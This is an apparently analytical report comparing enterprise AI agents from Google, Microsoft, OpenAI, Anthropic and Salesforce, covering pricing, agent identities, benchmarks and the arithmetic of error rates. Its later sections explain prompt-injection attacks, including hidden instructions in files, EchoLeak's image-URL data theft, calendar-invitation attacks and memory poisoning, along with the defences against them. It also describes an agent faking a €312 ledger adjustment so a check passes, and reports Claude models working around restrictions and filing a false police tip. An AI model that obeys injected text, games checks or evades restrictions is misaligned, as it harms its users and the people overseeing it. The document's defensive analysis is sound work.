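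| Price | Reportedly no extra charge; cost of heavy use unclear | By usage | From $20 a month | From $20 a month | $2 per conversation at launch; later also per action |
| Availability | Most likely still private preview | Early access since 17 November | General | Paying subscribers | General |

### Microsoft's Autopilot

Microsoft 365 is the main alternative to Google Workspace. It includes Outlook for email, Teams for chat and meetings, and Word, Excel and PowerPoint. *‘A new OS for work’* (Constantin, 2026) describes three sections in its new Copilot app. In Home, employees can chat with an AI model or hand a task to Cowork, an agent that completes it. In Code, they can describe a small app or dashboard and have Copilot build it. The third section is Autopilot, an agent that runs in the cloud. The user gives it a name, a role and a goal.

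rquickenden (2026), in *Copilot Autopilot is coming…*, separates the three by the kind of work people give them. Chat answers a question, Cowork does a job with several steps, and Autopilot takes on a continuing responsibility. At the travel company, the one-page update on the booking site would be a job for Cowork. Keeping the manager informed every week until the site launches would be a job for Autopilot. Google offers both through its general agent, and adds coworker agents for roles that a whole team shares.

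In its October product news, Microsoft (2026) describes Autopilot as having "its own account, mailbox, and files". It can also use its own remote computer and the user's local files. Microsoft calls it a personal agent, though colleagues can work with it if the company allows this. Google's personal agent, by contrast, has no mailbox, and its agents with mailboxes can serve a team. If all 300 employees of the travel company used Autopilot, the company would have up to 300 extra accounts to manage, compared with none if they all used the general Gemini agent.

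In a demonstration that rquickenden describes, an Autopilot named Sebastian prepared 40 replies to Teams conversations and put them in a queue where the user could edit them. Sebastian must have been able to read the user's conversations, even though Autopilot has a separate account. If colleagues can also write to Sebastian, Microsoft has to stop them from using it to learn about chats they were never part of, which is the same problem as with the contracts agent and its three users. Microsoft mentions access controls and approval steps, which should help if administrators set them up well.

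Autopilot grew out of Microsoft's experiments with OpenClaw, an open-source personal agent. Constantin quotes Microsoft executive Jacob Andreou as saying that the autonomy and flexibility of a good long-running agent also make it "absolutely terrifying to an IT admin".

Microsoft offers those administrators Agent 365, a product for monitoring and controlling agents. It shows who is using them, what they can access and what they cost. In November, Microsoft (2026) reported that organisations had registered more than 50 million agents in it since May. That count probably includes many agents that nobody uses, and it doesn't show how many have a mailbox. Agent 365 also covers agents from other companies, so Microsoft can keep a supervisory role even when a customer prefers a competitor's agents.

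Autopilot was not generally available in the autumn. Millward (2026), in *Home, Code, Autopilot Mark Major Microsoft Copilot Overhaul*, reported that a private preview would begin at the end of September. On 17 November, at Microsoft's Ignite conference, Spataro (2026), in *Copilot at Microsoft Ignite*, announced that Autopilot was starting to reach customers in Frontier, Microsoft's early-access programme. Office Watch's *Microsoft Ignite 2026* (2026) counted 215 new features at the conference and found that only 76, not including Autopilot, were generally available.

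The price is also hard to predict. Microsoft bills Autopilot by usage, separately from the $30 licence for Microsoft 365 Copilot. If the travel company bought that licence for every employee, it would pay $9,000 a month before any Autopilot charges. Millward adds that usage billing is on by default from 2 November for eligible services under Microsoft's Copilot licences for small and medium-sized businesses. A small company that doesn't check this setting could get an unexpected bill.

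### OpenAI's dots

OpenAI has no established office suite, so a dot has to connect to other companies' software. It can connect to more than 4,000 apps, according to OpenAI's *dots のご紹介* (2026), the Japanese version of the launch announcement. Each dot has its own cloud computer, where it can work around the clock, and people can reach it through ChatGPT, text messages, Slack or Teams.

The dot works on a cloud computer but does not usually have a separate identity, because the mail and files it uses usually belong to the user. *OpenAI Unveils Dots, a Paid Work-Focused AI Agent, at Dev Day* (2026) summarises the journalist Casey Newton's trial of a dot for the newsletter Platformer. The dot declined a radio interview that clashed with Newton's schedule, drafted an email to a lawyer and answered a bookkeeper's questions. It also helped with an insurance broker's form by finding the lease,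 searching city websites and checking budget documents. All of this depended on access to Newton's own information. A coworker agent at Google would have started without that access, so somebody would have had to share the calendar, the lease and the budget with it.

Dots are much easier to get than the Gemini agent or Autopilot. At first, people with a personal account needed ChatGPT Pro, which starts at $100 a month (Keverenge, 2026, *OpenAI brings its always-on Dots AI agents to ChatGPT Plus users worldwide*). On 2 December, OpenAI extended dots to the $20 Plus plan (Bonifacic, 2026, *OpenAI brings its Dots personal agents to users*). OpenAI's *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT* also lists both Business plans, and OpenAI turns dots on by default for companies with ChatGPT Enterprise.

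Those companies will soon have to decide whether to pay for dots. oaoage's *dots* (2026) reports that Enterprise customers can use it free until 13 January 2027 and will pay from the next day. A company that does nothing may find in January that its staff rely on an agent it hasn't budgeted for. OpenAI has also temporarily raised the usage limits on the other plans, so December is a poor month for judging how much work $20 normally buys.

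Dots can log in to websites with saved passwords once the user approves. In the US, Plus and Pro subscribers can also let them make purchases, but must approve each one. These features suit an individual better than a company, where the person approving a purchase may not have the authority to spend the money.

OpenAI's *Introducing dots* presents specialist dots, a separate offer for organisations. A specialist dot is probably the closest match to a coworker agent, since it works for an organisation. Companies can bring specialist dots into Microsoft's Agent 365, so an IT department could supervise an OpenAI agent with Microsoft's software.

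Meta's Muse is in a different market because it launched as a free consumer agent. Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, has said the company will fund it by taking a cut of transactions. That makes sense for an agent that books holidays, but not for one that checks a company's hotel contracts, because checking a contract involves no purchase.

### Claude Cowork and Agentforce

Claude Cowork began on the user's own computer. The user gives Claude access to a folder, and Claude reads, changes and creates files there, for instance by turning a pile of scanned receipts into a spreadsheet. Connectors let it use mail and documents in Workspace or Microsoft 365 as well. This is convenient for one person's files, but a job that depends on one person's laptop is a poor fit for a role that a team shares. (Microsoft's Cowork has a similar name because Microsoft developed it with Anthropic.)

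Anthropic is also unusual in this market because it supplies its competitors. The Gemini agent can use Claude, and so can Copilot, where employees can choose between OpenAI and Anthropic models or let the software pick. If the travel company liked Claude's writing, it could get it from Anthropic, Google or Microsoft, and the choice would then depend on accounts, connections and price.

Salesforce started from customer records. Its Agentforce, generally available since October 2024, lets a company build agents for sales and customer service. When an agent helps an employee, it works with that employee's permissions. An agent that answers customers has its own user record in Salesforce, and an administrator sets its permissions. At the travel company, such an agent could have access only to bookings and change one for a customer at three in the morning.

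Customers can easily compare Salesforce's original price of $2 per conversation with the value of the work. If an agent settles 1,000 customer questions, the company pays $2,000 and can compare that with the cost of a call centre. Nobody can make the same calculation for a task such as "keep the booking-site project on track", which may take an agent ten steps one week and 400 the next. Vendors of general agents therefore have good reason to charge by usage, even though customers find usage charges harder to plan for.

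### Was the email address new?

Software with its own email address is much older than the Gemini agent. From 2014, the New York company x.ai offered a scheduling assistant named Amy. A user copied Amy into an email, and Amy emailed the other people to agree on a meeting time. In the early years, human staff checked much of what the software did. Amy could only schedule meetings, but to the people who received its emails, it looked like a colleague with an email address.

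Google had itself shown a version of the idea at its I/O conference in May 2024, when it demonstrated Chip, a Gemini-based "AI Teammate" with its own Workspace account. VentureBeat's *google says gemini powered automations coming to workspace next month* quotes a Google executive, Pappu, who described an AI Teammate as "an AI coworker that does a specific task" and wanted to eventually offer it at scale. Google's private preview of coworker agents came almost two and a half years after that demonstration.

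Microsoft was also earlier. It introduced Agent 365 at its Ignite conference in November 2025 (Microsoft, 2026). Around the same time it described "agentic users", which are agents with their own directory entry, email address and Teams account. This is better evidence that Microsoft came first than Autopilot is. Microsoft gave Autopilot its own identity in September, but its plain statement that Autopilot has a mailbox dates from 30 October, three weeks after Google's launch.

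The developer Baeke (2026), in *Autopilots*, shows in detail how Microsoft's version works. (Microsoft uses "autopilot" both for its personal agent and for this wider type, which companies can build themselves.) Baeke built DocHelper, an agent that reads the documents people send it, summarises them and pulls out the important fields. An agent of this kind comes into being in several steps:

1. A developer creates a blueprint in Entra, Microsoft's system for managing accounts. Baeke compares it to a job description, because it defines a type of agent.
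2. The blueprint lists the permissions that this type of agent needs, such as reading the mail it receives. They have no effect until an administrator agrees to them.
3. When somebody "hires" an agent, Entra creates an identity and a user account for it. The account comes with a mailbox and access to Teams.
4. The agent gets a manager and a place in the organisation chart. Colleagues can then email it, chat with it, or mention it in a comment in Word, Excel or PowerPoint.

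Every agent made from one blueprint starts with the same approved permissions. If the travel company wanted an invoice agent for each of six offices, an administrator would approve the permissions once. But if the blueprint mistakenly included access to all files, all six agents would get it. The individual agents hold no passwords or other secrets. The blueprint obtains the tokens they need, so there are fewer secrets for an attacker to steal.

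Outsiders can see the subdomain in a coworker agent's address, unlike an agent's place in an organisation chart. Microsoft, however, makes one person the agent's manager from the start. For the contracts agent, that would settle who is responsible when it sends the hotel the wrong file, or at least whom to call first.

Creating such an agent also seems to take less work with Google than with Microsoft. Dotson reported that Google's general agent can create coworkers itself, whereas Baeke found that the code for DocHelper had to do more than readers might expect. But people who aren't developers can now make such agents for Microsoft 365 too. Heil (2026) writes in *Agent Governance Is a Team Sport* that some agents from Copilot Studio, Microsoft's tool for building agents with little or no code, can have an account, a directory profile and a place in the organisation chart. Any advantage in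 convenience may therefore be small, and few people outside Google have been able to test it.

OpenAI will soon offer email addresses too. Keverenge reports that users will be able to copy a dot into an email, much as people once did with Amy. By the time most of Google's customers can create a coworker agent, email addresses will probably be a normal feature of such products.

### Does the launch create a new category?

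Mahmoud Ramin, an analyst at the research firm Info-Tech, argues that Google's launch does not create a new product category. Microsoft and OpenAI had both presented similar agents before Google did, which supports his view. Microsoft even had a counterpart to the coworker's account. CBS News also treated the launch as Google's entry into a race to offer office assistants.

The best reply on Google's behalf is that, even if all this is true, Google is in a better position to make such an agent useful because it owns the office suite where the work happens, the models that do it and the cloud that runs them. eWeek's *Google Unveils New AI Agent Tools for Enterprise as Competition Heats Up* made part of this case in April. Anthropic and OpenAI had gained early traction with agents, but millions of businesses already used Workspace, which should make it easier for Google to bring agents into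 their daily work.

Owning all three has some practical benefits. If the booking-site update is wrong because the agent read an old budget, the travel company has one supplier to complain to. If a dot made the same mistake in Workspace, OpenAI could blame the connection while Google blamed the dot. Google also doesn't have to pay another company when a job runs on Flash or Argon, so it has more room to cut prices. And it can change Gmail and the agent together, for example by adding a button that sends an email thread to a coworker.

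The models are the weakest part of the argument. Google offers Claude alongside its own models, and Microsoft has made its use of outside models a selling point. Spataro writes that "no single lab is the best at everything". A company with a suite and a cloud can get good models from others much more easily than a company with good models can get a suite that millions of businesses already use.

Microsoft has such a suite. According to Spataro, Microsoft 365 holds more than 19.5 exabytes (19.5 billion gigabytes) of data, and customers add 90 billion emails, 15 billion Teams messages and 10 billion files every week. The case for Google is therefore a case for whichever suite a company already uses. The travel company has a strong reason to choose the Gemini agent, because its mail and files are in Workspace. A bank that has used Outlook for twenty years has the same reason to choose Autopilot,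 and the Gemini agent would be one more outside product that needs permission to read its mail. Google's launch will probably do more to keep Workspace customers than to win over Microsoft's.

So Ramin is right about the category, but this should matter little to a buyer. The travel company needs an agent that can find the right budget sheet, whether or not it is a new kind of agent.

### Competing inside someone else's suite

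Outside agents can read a company's mail only on terms set by the vendor of its office suite, which decides what actions they may take, how many requests they may make and what they pay. From February 2027, for example, Google's rules will limit who may send mail.

Limits on the number of requests can matter as much as limits on actions. An index of old messages and files helps an agent work out which of several "final" budgets is the real one. Suppose each of the travel company's 300 employees receives 40 emails on each of 250 working days a year. Over three years, they would receive 9 million messages. If the suite's owner let an outside company read 100,000 a day (an invented limit), copying them all would take 90 days. Google already stores the messages, so it can build its index without asking anyone.

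Spataro makes a related point about Work IQ, the Microsoft software that selects relevant information for Copilot. Spataro argues that an agent needs to identify what matters for the task as well as have access to the data. That is true, and it helps explain why outside companies want to index the data in advance.

Salesforce set a precedent for refusing them in May 2025, when it changed the terms for Slack, which it owns, so that other companies could no longer copy messages in bulk or keep a long-term index of them. They could still search Slack when a user asked a question. Salesforce presented the change as protection for customers' data, and it does reduce the number of copies that could leak. It also made it harder for companies that sold search across all of a customer's software to compete with Salesforce's own products. Outsiders can rarely tell whether such a change is meant more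 to protect data or to hinder competitors.

Suite owners also have a price advantage. They can include an agent in a subscription that customers already pay for, as Google reportedly plans to do, while a competitor has to charge an extra $20 or $30 per person. Something similar happened with Teams. Slack complained to the European Commission in 2020 that Microsoft was tying Teams to its office suite, and in September 2025 Microsoft made binding commitments to sell versions of the suite without Teams at a lower price. An agent that comes free with a suite could win most of its market in less than the five years that case took.

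Still, Google and Microsoft can't completely close their suites to rival agents. Google's own agent needs access to Microsoft 365, and Google would have a weak case for demanding it if it shut Microsoft's agents out of Gmail. Both companies also sell Anthropic's models to their customers, which gives Anthropic some influence over how they treat its agent. A small company with a good invoice agent has no suite or models to bargain with. A rule change will probably hurt it most, because it may have only a few developers to rebuild its connection.

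Email offers a partial way around these controls. It is an open standard, so a dot with its own address can receive messages from Gmail or Outlook without a connector. An employee at the travel company could copy the dot into a thread with a hotel and ask it to track the deadlines. The dot would have access only to what people sent it, so it couldn't look up last year's contract. Each message would also send company data to OpenAI, so a cautious administrator might block the address.

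OpenAI may also try to depend less on other companies' suites. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI unveils 'dots' to rival to Meta's Muse*, counted more than 20 new products on the day of the dots launch, and Fortune described one as a potential competitor to Google Workspace. Companies would be slow to switch. The travel company would have to move 300 mailboxes and years of shared files, and its hotels would still send contracts as Word documents.

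## How well does it work?

Nobody outside Google and its preview customers knows how often the Gemini agent completes a long job correctly. Google gave no independent measure of this at launch, and no independent test, customer study or hands-on review seems to have appeared by early December.

The one performance figure given at the launch was for hardware. Google said its new TPU 8i chip offers 80% better price-performance than the previous generation, Europa Press reports. A better chip can make the agent cheaper to run, but the figure doesn't measure how often the agent does a job correctly.

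### Google's adoption figures

According to Сизов, Pichai opened the October event by saying that Gemini has more than a billion monthly active users and that nearly 90% of the Fortune 100 (the hundred largest US companies by revenue) use Gemini Enterprise. Google also said that nearly 500 customers had each processed over a trillion tokens in a year. Fernandez adds that nearly 80% of Google Cloud's customers use its AI products, but warns that Google's percentages are not an independent measure of satisfaction or actual deployment.

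All these figures describe products that existed before the agent. Hardly any customers had access to the agent when Pichai spoke, so it can't have contributed much to the totals. The Fortune 100 figure also doesn't measure how much each company uses Gemini Enterprise, so a bank where 50 people search for files with it may count the same as one where 50,000 people use it all day.

*Google Cloud Next 26 Highlights*, a forum repost of Google's April announcement, reports that 330 customers had already used more than a trillion tokens each over the previous 12 months. The number of such customers therefore grew by about half in under six months, before Google announced the agent.

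Token counts are a poor guide to success because failed jobs use tokens too. In the earlier cost example, a 200-step job used about 24 million tokens, so a trillion tokens would cover roughly 42,000 such jobs, whether or not they succeeded. If the agent failed at half of them and ran those again, the customer's token use would rise by 50%. If Google split each job between two sub-agents, token use would fall by about 40% for the same work.

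### What would a customer result look like?

A named customer could provide much better evidence by measuring the same job before and after it started using the agent. No customer seems to have published such a result. The numbers Kurian gave in April for Virgin Voyages and GE Appliances were pre-launch counts of agents.

When customer results appear, the details of the baseline will matter. Suppose an employee at the travel company needs 90 minutes to write a project update by hand. With the agent, the employee spends 5 minutes on the request and 20 minutes checking the draft, an apparent saving of 72%. But if one draft in five is unusable and the employee has to write the update by hand, the average rises to 43 minutes and the saving falls to 52%. A vendor could truthfully report 72% by counting only the successful drafts.

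Even the 52% figure does not account for errors nobody noticed. To count those, the company would have to check a sample of finished updates against the original records, which few customers are likely to do for a vendor's success story.

### How good are the models?

There is much more evidence about the models. The agent can use Flash, Argon and Claude, but Dotson does not give version numbers for Flash or Claude. The testing firm Artificial Analysis has published results for several Gemini models, including Argon.

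Artificial Analysis' Intelligence Index combines tests of reasoning, knowledge, coding and other skills into one score. *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026) gives Argon 53 points, level with OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and 12 points above Gemini 3.8 Flash. Artificial Analysis attributes Argon's gains to fewer hallucinations (made-up statements) and better performance as an agent. However, Argon used an average of 62,000 output tokens per task, compared with 27,000 for GPT-6 Astra.

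Google has since released stronger models. Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026) put Carbon in first place in late October, when only selected users had access to it. Three weeks later, Artificial Analysis' *Google continues to accelerate its release cadence with Gemini 4 Neon* (2026) ranked Neon third, one point ahead of Carbon but behind newer models from OpenAI and Anthropic. Neon took about 21 minutes per task, compared with 36 for Carbon.

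| Model | Known role in the Gemini agent | Intelligence Index | Office-work rating (AA-Briefcase) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | The agent uses a Flash model, version not named | 41 (September) | |
| Gemini 4 Argon | Used for long jobs | 53 (September) | 1483 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | None announced | 59 (October) | 1609 |
| Gemini 4 Neon | None announced | 61 (November) | 1700 |

Small differences between months mean little, because the tests change. On Artificial Analysis' separate index for coding agents, Carbon fell from 59 in October to 55 in November. Claude Opus 5.5 also fell by four points, so the index most likely became harder.

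Neon may already run some of the agent's work, but there is no public confirmation. Constantin (2026), in *‘3x the speed and 60% of the cost’*, reported that Neon replaced Argon in the Gemini app, which is a different product from the agent.

### Tests of office work

AA-Briefcase, the office-work test in the table, resembles the agent's work more closely than a general index does. It uses Elo ratings, in which the gap between two ratings predicts how often one side wins. On the usual Elo scale, Carbon's 126-point lead over Argon means Carbon would win about two comparisons in three. In the same October results, Kimi K3.1 Pro had 1678 points and would beat Argon about three times in four. The model Google chose for the agent's long jobs was therefore well behind the best on this test within three weeks of the launch.

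The sub-scores are a little more favorable to Argon. Carbon gained 293 points for presentation but only 120 for analytical quality, so Argon's biggest weakness compared with Carbon was how its work looked. An employee who checks the booking-site update will notice a clumsy layout at once and can fix it in a few minutes, but is much more likely to miss a mistake in the analysis.

The travel company can't tell from an Elo rating whether a document is good enough to send, because the rating only compares models with each other. Even if every model put a wrong figure in half its reports, one of them would still rank first.

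Zapier, which sells software for connecting business apps, has a test called AutomationBench that gives an absolute score. AiSeek's *Google introduces Gemini 4 Neon, ranked #3 overall at its xhigh level* (2026) reports that Neon came first with 56.3%, according to Google. If that is the share of tasks completed, the top model failed almost 44 in 100. Google also says Neon leads two specialist tests, Legal Research Bench and Tax Agent Bench. Those results would interest the banks and legal departments Google wants as customers, if the agent gets Neon.

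### From a model's score to the agent's work

A model's score depends partly on its settings. On GDP.pdf, a test of visual reasoning, Neon scored 33.4% at its "high" thinking level but 28.0% at "xhigh", where it thinks for longer. Google has not said which level the Gemini agent uses for which job.

The scores also depend on the software around each model. Artificial Analysis ran Neon's coding tests in Google's Antigravity and Claude's in Anthropic's Claude Code. When the Gemini agent uses Claude, it runs it with Google's tools, so Claude could do better or worse than it did in the tests.

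The agent has some advantages over a model being tested on a benchmark. At the travel company, a skill could list the headings the manager expects, and the agent's memory could include the manager's complaint about the last update. But benchmark designers normally provide the files a task needs, while the agent may have to find the right ones itself, for example by choosing between two budgets with "final" in their names.

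Argon's score is irrelevant to jobs that the router sends to Flash. Сизов reports that users can also choose the model themselves. An employee could therefore choose Argon for an important update, if the administrator allows it.

### Cheating on tasks

An agent can also cheat, for example by meeting the wording of a request without doing the work. Suppose the accountant asks for the hotel payments to match the bank statement. An honest agent would report a €312 difference it can't explain, but one that cheats might add a €312 line called "adjustment" to make the totals match.

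The accountant would probably accept the result and might not find the false entry until an audit. Cheating could go unnoticed longest on the simple jobs that the router sends to Flash, because people are least likely to check those.

### Why long jobs fail more often

Small error rates add up over a long job. Suppose the booking-site update takes 20 steps, the agent gets each step right 99% of the time, and a mistake in one step doesn't change the chance of a mistake in another. The chance that all 20 steps are right is 0.99²⁰, or about 82%. At 95% per step, it is about 36%. In general, the chance of completing *n* steps without an error is *p*ⁿ, where *p* is the success rate per step.

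| Steps in the job | 95% success per step | 99% success per step | 99.9% success per step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 36% | 82% | 98% |
| 50 | 8% | 61% | 95% |
| 100 | Under 1% | 37% | 90% |
| 200 | Under 0.01% | 13% | 82% |

Google wants to leave the agent working for days, which is demanding because longer jobs require lower error rates. To have the same chance of finishing a job ten times as long without an error, an agent needs an error rate about ten times lower. To finish 90% of its 200-step jobs without an error, it could make only about one mistake in every 1,900 steps.

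Checking and retrying can help a great deal. Suppose a check after each step catches 80% of the mistakes and never rejects correct work, and the agent then tries the step once more with the same chance of success. At 95% per step, the effective success rate rises to 98.8%:

0.95 + 0.05 × 0.80 × 0.95 = 0.988

The share of 20-step jobs finished without errors rises from 36% to about 79%. If each step succeeds 99% of the time, the share rises from 82% to about 96%. At the lower success rate, the agent would repeat only 4 steps in 100, so most of the extra cost would come from the checks.

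This calculation assumes a second attempt is as likely to succeed as the first. That is reasonable if the first attempt failed because Jira was briefly unavailable. It is much too optimistic if the agent misunderstood the request, since it will probably misunderstand it again. If retrying fixed only half of the mistakes the check caught, 54% of 20-step jobs would have no errors, instead of 79%.

The check is more reliable for some tasks than for others. A program can reliably confirm that a column adds up or that a file exists, but it is harder to confirm that a half-page summary includes everything important from three months of Slack messages. If the same model writes the summary and checks it, it may overlook the same condition twice. An agent can also pass a check without doing the work. For example, the €312 adjustment would satisfy any check that only compared the totals.

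A person's review at the end has limits too. Suppose the employee catches three quarters of the faulty updates. If each step is right 95% of the time and there are no automatic checks, about 64 updates in 100 would contain a mistake, and 16 of those would still reach the manager. At 99%, about 5 would reach the manager. The employee would also have far fewer drafts to repair, which probably makes a careful review more likely.

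### Why real steps are not independent

Real mistakes tend to come in groups. If the agent opens the rejected budget in step 3, the total in step 8, the chart in step 11 and the conclusion in step 19 will all be wrong. Some jobs are also harder, perhaps because the records are messy or the request is vague.

Grouped mistakes can leave more jobs free of mistakes than the simple formula predicts. If the agent does 100 jobs of 20 steps each and gets 5% of the steps wrong, it makes 100 mistakes. If these are spread at random, about 36 jobs have none. If they all fall in the same 10 jobs, the other 90 have none, but those 10 average 10 mistakes each. The company would prefer the second pattern, especially if it could tell which jobs were likely to go wrong, because it could give those to a person and leave the rest to the agent.

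Later steps can also reveal earlier mistakes. If the agent reads the wrong column of a spreadsheet, its program may crash because the column contains names instead of numbers, and the agent can then go back and correct the mistake. Not every mistake spoils the result. A search that returns nothing useful wastes a little time, but a wrong launch date could lead the manager to book an advertising campaign for the wrong month.

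Errors with a shared cause are a bigger problem for a company that relies on agreement between agents. Three sub-agents that use the same model and read the same outdated plan may all give January as the launch date. Their agreement is closer to one confirmation than three. A sub-agent with a different model could help if the first model had misread the plan, but not if the plan was wrong.

### Testing the agent on old jobs

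A company with access to the agent could learn more from its own past work than from any of these benchmarks. The travel company might take 50 project updates that employees wrote last year, give the agent the same requests and the records as they stood at the time, and have someone compare the agent's updates with the originals. The company would need to hide the originals from the agent, which could otherwise find them in Drive and copy them.

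The testers should decide beforehand which mistakes count as failures. A wrong date or amount clearly should count, but an awkward sentence probably shouldn't. The testers should also record how long each check took. They should run some jobs several times, because an agent may choose different steps each time.

Even if all 50 updates were correct, the true failure rate could plausibly be as high as 6%. To be fairly confident that it was below 1%, the company would need about 300 jobs in a row without a failure, and it would have to start again if Google changed the model.

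## What can go wrong, and who is responsible?

Tests on old project updates would show the travel company how often the agent makes mistakes when nobody is trying to trick it. They would show almost nothing about attacks, because last year's records probably contain no emails written to mislead an AI agent.

### Prompt injection

Prompt injection is text in an email, file or web page that an AI system wrongly treats as instructions. For example, a hotel's price list sent to the contracts agent could include a line in tiny white letters requesting the prices the company has agreed with other hotels. A person would see an empty margin, but the agent would read the line and might send the prices.

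A database can keep commands separate from data, so it can store the surname "Delete" without treating it as a command. But a language model receives the lawyer's request, the skill and the price list as one sequence of tokens. Developers can mark where the price list begins and train the model to ignore any instructions inside it, which makes the model likely to ignore them but doesn't guarantee it. For this reason, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre warned in December 2025 that prompt injection may never have a complete fix, and advised organisations to limit the damage from a successful attack.

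An attacker who wants to steal information needs the agent to have three things: access to private data, exposure to text from strangers, and a way to send information out. The programmer Simon Willison named this combination the "lethal trifecta" in June 2025. If any of the three is missing, the theft fails. For example, an agent with no way to send anything out might copy the other hotels' prices into a summary for the lawyer, who would be puzzled, but the attacker would get nothing. (Sabotage needs less. An attacker who wants the agent to delete a file doesn't need to receive anything back.)

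A mailbox can expose the agent to text from strangers if outsiders can write to it, and can provide a way to send data out if the agent can send mail from it. The private data comes mostly from the files people share.

| Setup | Private data | Text from strangers | Way out |
|---|---|---|---|
| General agent in an employee's account | Probably everything the employee can open | Yes, in the employee's inbox | Yes, if it can send without approval |
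| Coworker agent that only colleagues can email | What people share with it or tell it | Only what colleagues pass on | No direct way by email |
| Coworker agent that outsiders can email, but that only drafts replies | The same | Yes | Only if a person sends the draft |
| Coworker agent that exchanges mail with anyone | The same | Yes | Yes |

The general agent has no mailbox of its own, but it may be more exposed than a coworker agent because it reads an inbox full of mail from strangers and can open far more files. A coworker agent that handles only signed contracts could leak only those contracts and the messages people had sent it.

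Blocking outside senders stops an attacker from writing to the agent directly and as often as they like. But if the buyer forwards the hotel's price list, the hidden line in it still reaches the agent.

The agent also needs a rule for whose emails count as requests. Google's consumer agent Spark takes tasks through a dedicated Gmail address, according to The Next Web's *Gemini Spark, a 24/7 agentic assistant you can email like a colleague* (2026). Software can reject forged mail and tasks from unapproved senders, but the forwarded price list would pass both checks because the buyer really did send it.

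### Two attacks from 2025

In June 2025, the security company Aim Security disclosed a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot that it named EchoLeak. An attacker only had to email hidden instructions to an employee, who did not have to open the email or click anything. When the employee later asked Copilot about a related subject, Copilot could retrieve the email along with the employee's own files. The instructions then got Copilot to put confidential information into the web address of an image. When the employee's browser tried to load the image, it sent the information to the attacker.

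Microsoft rated the flaw as critical and fixed it on its own servers, so customers didn't have to install anything. It said it knew of no affected customers. The attack had got past several protections, including a filter meant to detect prompt injection.

EchoLeak worked even though Copilot never sent an email. Stopping an agent from sending mail therefore blocks only the most obvious way to leak information, because links, images, shared documents and connectors can also carry it to an outsider.

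Two months later, Nassi, Cohen and Yair showed in *Invitation Is All You Need* (2025) that calendar invitations could be used against Gemini. They put instructions in an invitation and waited for the user to ask Gemini about the day's events. In their demonstrations, Gemini then deleted appointments, started a video call, and opened the shutters and switched on the boiler in a flat with connected devices. The researchers rated 73% of the threats they analysed as high or critical.

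The researchers had told Google about the attacks in February, and Google added protections before they published. These included better detection of suspicious text and more requests for the user's confirmation. Nothing suggests that either attack would work in its original form on the Gemini agent. But the calendar study still matters for coworker agents because each has a calendar as well as a mailbox. If the travel company blocks outside email to an agent but lets outsiders invite it to meetings, strangers can still send it text through the invitations.

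### Defences against injected instructions

Google described its defences for Gemini in a June 2025 post, *Mitigating prompt injection attacks with a layered defense strategy*. Classifiers look for malicious instructions in emails and files. Extra text instructs the model to stick to the user's task. Other software removes suspicious links and stops outside images from loading, which addresses the kind of data leak seen in EchoLeak. Gemini asks for confirmation before some risky actions, and Google tells users when it has blocked an attack.

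Each layer makes an attack harder, but an open mailbox lets attackers try many times with little effort. Suppose the layers together stop 99% of malicious emails and an attacker sends 200. If each email's chance of success were independent, the probability that at least one works would be 1 − 0.99²⁰⁰, or about 87%. If the layers stopped 99.9%, it would still be about 18%. Real attempts are not independent, since a filter that blocks one email will probably block similar ones. But a persistent attacker also learns from failures. In *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025), Nasr and colleagues adapted their attacks to 12 published defences and broke most of them more than 90% of the time.

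Another approach is to prevent the theft even when the trick works on the model. Debenedetti and colleagues, several of them at Google, built such a system in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (2025). One model receives only the user's request and writes a plan as a small program. A second model reads the untrusted text but can't use any tools. The software around them tracks where each piece of information came from and blocks it from being sent anywhere the rules forbid. The protected system completed 77% of a set of test tasks for agents, compared with 84% for an undefended one.

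A loss of seven percentage points is small in return for a guarantee. But this design works best when the user's request contains enough information to write the plan. A coworker agent that handles supplier mail often has to read an email to find out what the job is, which is close to the worst case for this design. Google doesn't seem to have said whether the Gemini agent uses anything similar.

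In 2026, Google put more emphasis on limiting what an agent can do after it reads something malicious. Its Workspace servers let most outside agents draft mail but not send it, which removes the easiest way for stolen data to leave, and Agent Gateway can block connections to unapproved services. These measures are consistent with the National Cyber Security Centre's advice because they still help when the model follows malicious instructions. Google does not appear to have published a success rate for attacks on the Gemini agent itself.

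Memory can make a successful attack last longer. If the contracts agent reads a malicious email and saves a note of new bank details for the Lisbon hotel, it may use the note weeks later in an unrelated job. Deleting the email would not remove the note. An administrator would need to see where each note came from and be able to delete every note from a given sender.

### Errors without an attacker

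An agent can also do harm when nobody has tried to trick it. On 9 October 2026, the day after Google's launch, Anthropic reported in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* that its Claude models had taken unintended actions on real websites, including some run by US government agencies. In most of the cases, Claude had met a restriction and worked around it instead of stopping.

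In one case in July, Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted a false tip to a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders. The tip was marked as spam, so it probably did little harm. The Business Times reported that the police still called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable". Anthropic described the overall impact of the incidents as minimal but suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations.

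The agent in this incident was not Google's. The Gemini agent can run on Claude, but it does so with Google's tools and permissions. The two Claude models that Google offers in the Gemini Enterprise app are also newer and larger than Haiku 4.5. The incident is still relevant because an agent contacted an outside organisation without being asked, and nobody noticed for weeks.

A less dramatic version could easily happen at the travel company. The lawyer asks the contracts agent when the company can leave its contract with the Lisbon hotel. The agent can't find the clause, so it emails the hotel to ask. This is a sensible way to get the answer, and a new employee might do the same, but the hotel now knows the company is thinking of leaving.

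A filter for malicious text would not have helped here, because the agent hadn't read any. The lawyer could have told the agent not to contact anyone, but people rarely list everything they don't want. A rule requiring approval before the agent writes to hotels would guard against both this mistake and a malicious price list. Limits on actions are generally more useful than filters alone because they can address both kinds of problem.

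Stan (2026) reports in *ICO secures data changes from 10 AI developers, turns to AI agents* that the UK's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), has asked OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and the UK's AI Security Institute about recent tests and deployments of agents. The ICO said that in some reported cases agents had bypassed protections, used unauthorised channels or reached outside systems such as Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Google isn't among the organisations listed, but its absence is weak evidence about the Gemini agent, because hardly anyone could use the agent at the time.

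### What the controls prevent

Some of Google's controls can stop a harmful action, while others mainly help people find out what happened. The table is based on the assumption that Google applies its existing controls to coworker agents.

| Control | What it can prevent | What it can't prevent | Use afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sharing only a few files | Leaks of all the other files | Leaks of the shared files or of what people told the agent | Shows which files were at risk |
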